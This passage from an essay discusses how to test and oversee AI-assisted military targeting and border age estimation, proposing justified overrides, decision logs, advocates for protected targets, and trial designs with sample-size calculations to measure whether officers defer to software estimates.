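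An army will sometimes need to strike a target with an expired label, such as a launcher about to fire. Requiring a reason to override the default would allow this while making the choice visible. The requirement alone may change little, because a commander could give "expediency" as the reason, or paste the same sentence into every box when there are hundreds of targets. It would do more if the commander had to state the evidence for military use and a second officer, who was not responsible for the pace of strikes, had to accept it. Similarly, a border officer would have to write what made the girl look "significantly over 18", and could not cite the software's agreement as a reason.

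Logs should record what each person saw when they decided, including the estimate, its date, the warnings and the software version. Investigators need to know whether a warning was visible or hidden behind another screen, which a record of the final click would not show. Logs do not prevent the first mistake, and officials can keep them secret, as the Minab investigation shows. An inspector with guaranteed access would reduce that secrecy. Logs can also be used to blame the last officer for a decision that commanders and designers had made almost inevitable.

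An appeal could help the girl if officials tell her what the software estimated and give her a lawyer before they move her. A person on a target list cannot appeal, so the nearest substitute is an official whose job is to argue that the person or building is protected, and who has the authority to delay the strike while someone checks. It is unknown how well such an advocate would work under pressure.

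### Testing the person and the system together

Testing a person and a system separately does not show how many mistakes they will make together. Suppose officers misclassify 28% of children as adults and software misclassifies 20%. If officials treat someone as an adult only when both agree, the combined error rate could be from 0% to 20%, depending on how often they misjudge the same children. If one judgement of "adult" is enough, it could be from 28% to 48%. These limits assume that officers ignore the software's estimate. Once they see it, they may change their minds, and neither original error rate necessarily applies.

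Even before anyone establishes the true ages, the planned trial in Dover could show whether the software's age estimates sway officers. Officers would first record a judgement for everyone. The software would then show its estimate for a randomly chosen half, and officers would record a second judgement for everyone. If they classed 43% of people as adults without the estimate and 50% with it, the software would be moving people out of protection. With 500 people in each half, that gap would be just large enough to distinguish from chance.

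To learn whether the changes were right, the Home Office needs cases with known ages. It should begin with documented volunteers and past cases rather than people whose housing depends on the answer. Researchers should count children classed as adults separately from adults classed as children, and record how often the estimate led officers to correct a mistake and how often it led them to make one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrongful exclusion from 10% to 15%, they would need about 700 judgements of children with the software and 700 without. Doing the same for each of NIST's 12 groups would take about 8,400 judgements with the software and 8,400 without. If that is impossible, the Home Office should still publish results for small groups, with their wide margins of error.

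A test of how officers use the system's estimates has to reproduce the conditions of the job. An officer who uses an estimate well when rested and looking at ten clear photographs may accept it without question at the end of a night shift with 60 people waiting. Officers who see hardly any children may also stop looking for them. Researchers should therefore vary the workload and the share of children among the cases.

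For targeting, an army could add buildings with deliberately outdated labels to the target list in an exercise and count how many the staff remove. If 20 of the entries are actually schools and hospitals and the staff miss five, the measured miss rate is 25%, but the true rate could be from about 9% to 49%. With 200 such entries, the same measured rate would have a margin of about 6 percentage points either way. The exercise should also include genuine military targets with old but correct labels, to measure how often the staff remove valid targets by mistake.

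During the exercise, the staff should work at the speed planned for a real campaign. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, says that armies use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Running the exercise at 100, 300 and 1,000 targets a day would show where the staff begin to miss schools, and commanders could limit strikes to a pace below that point.
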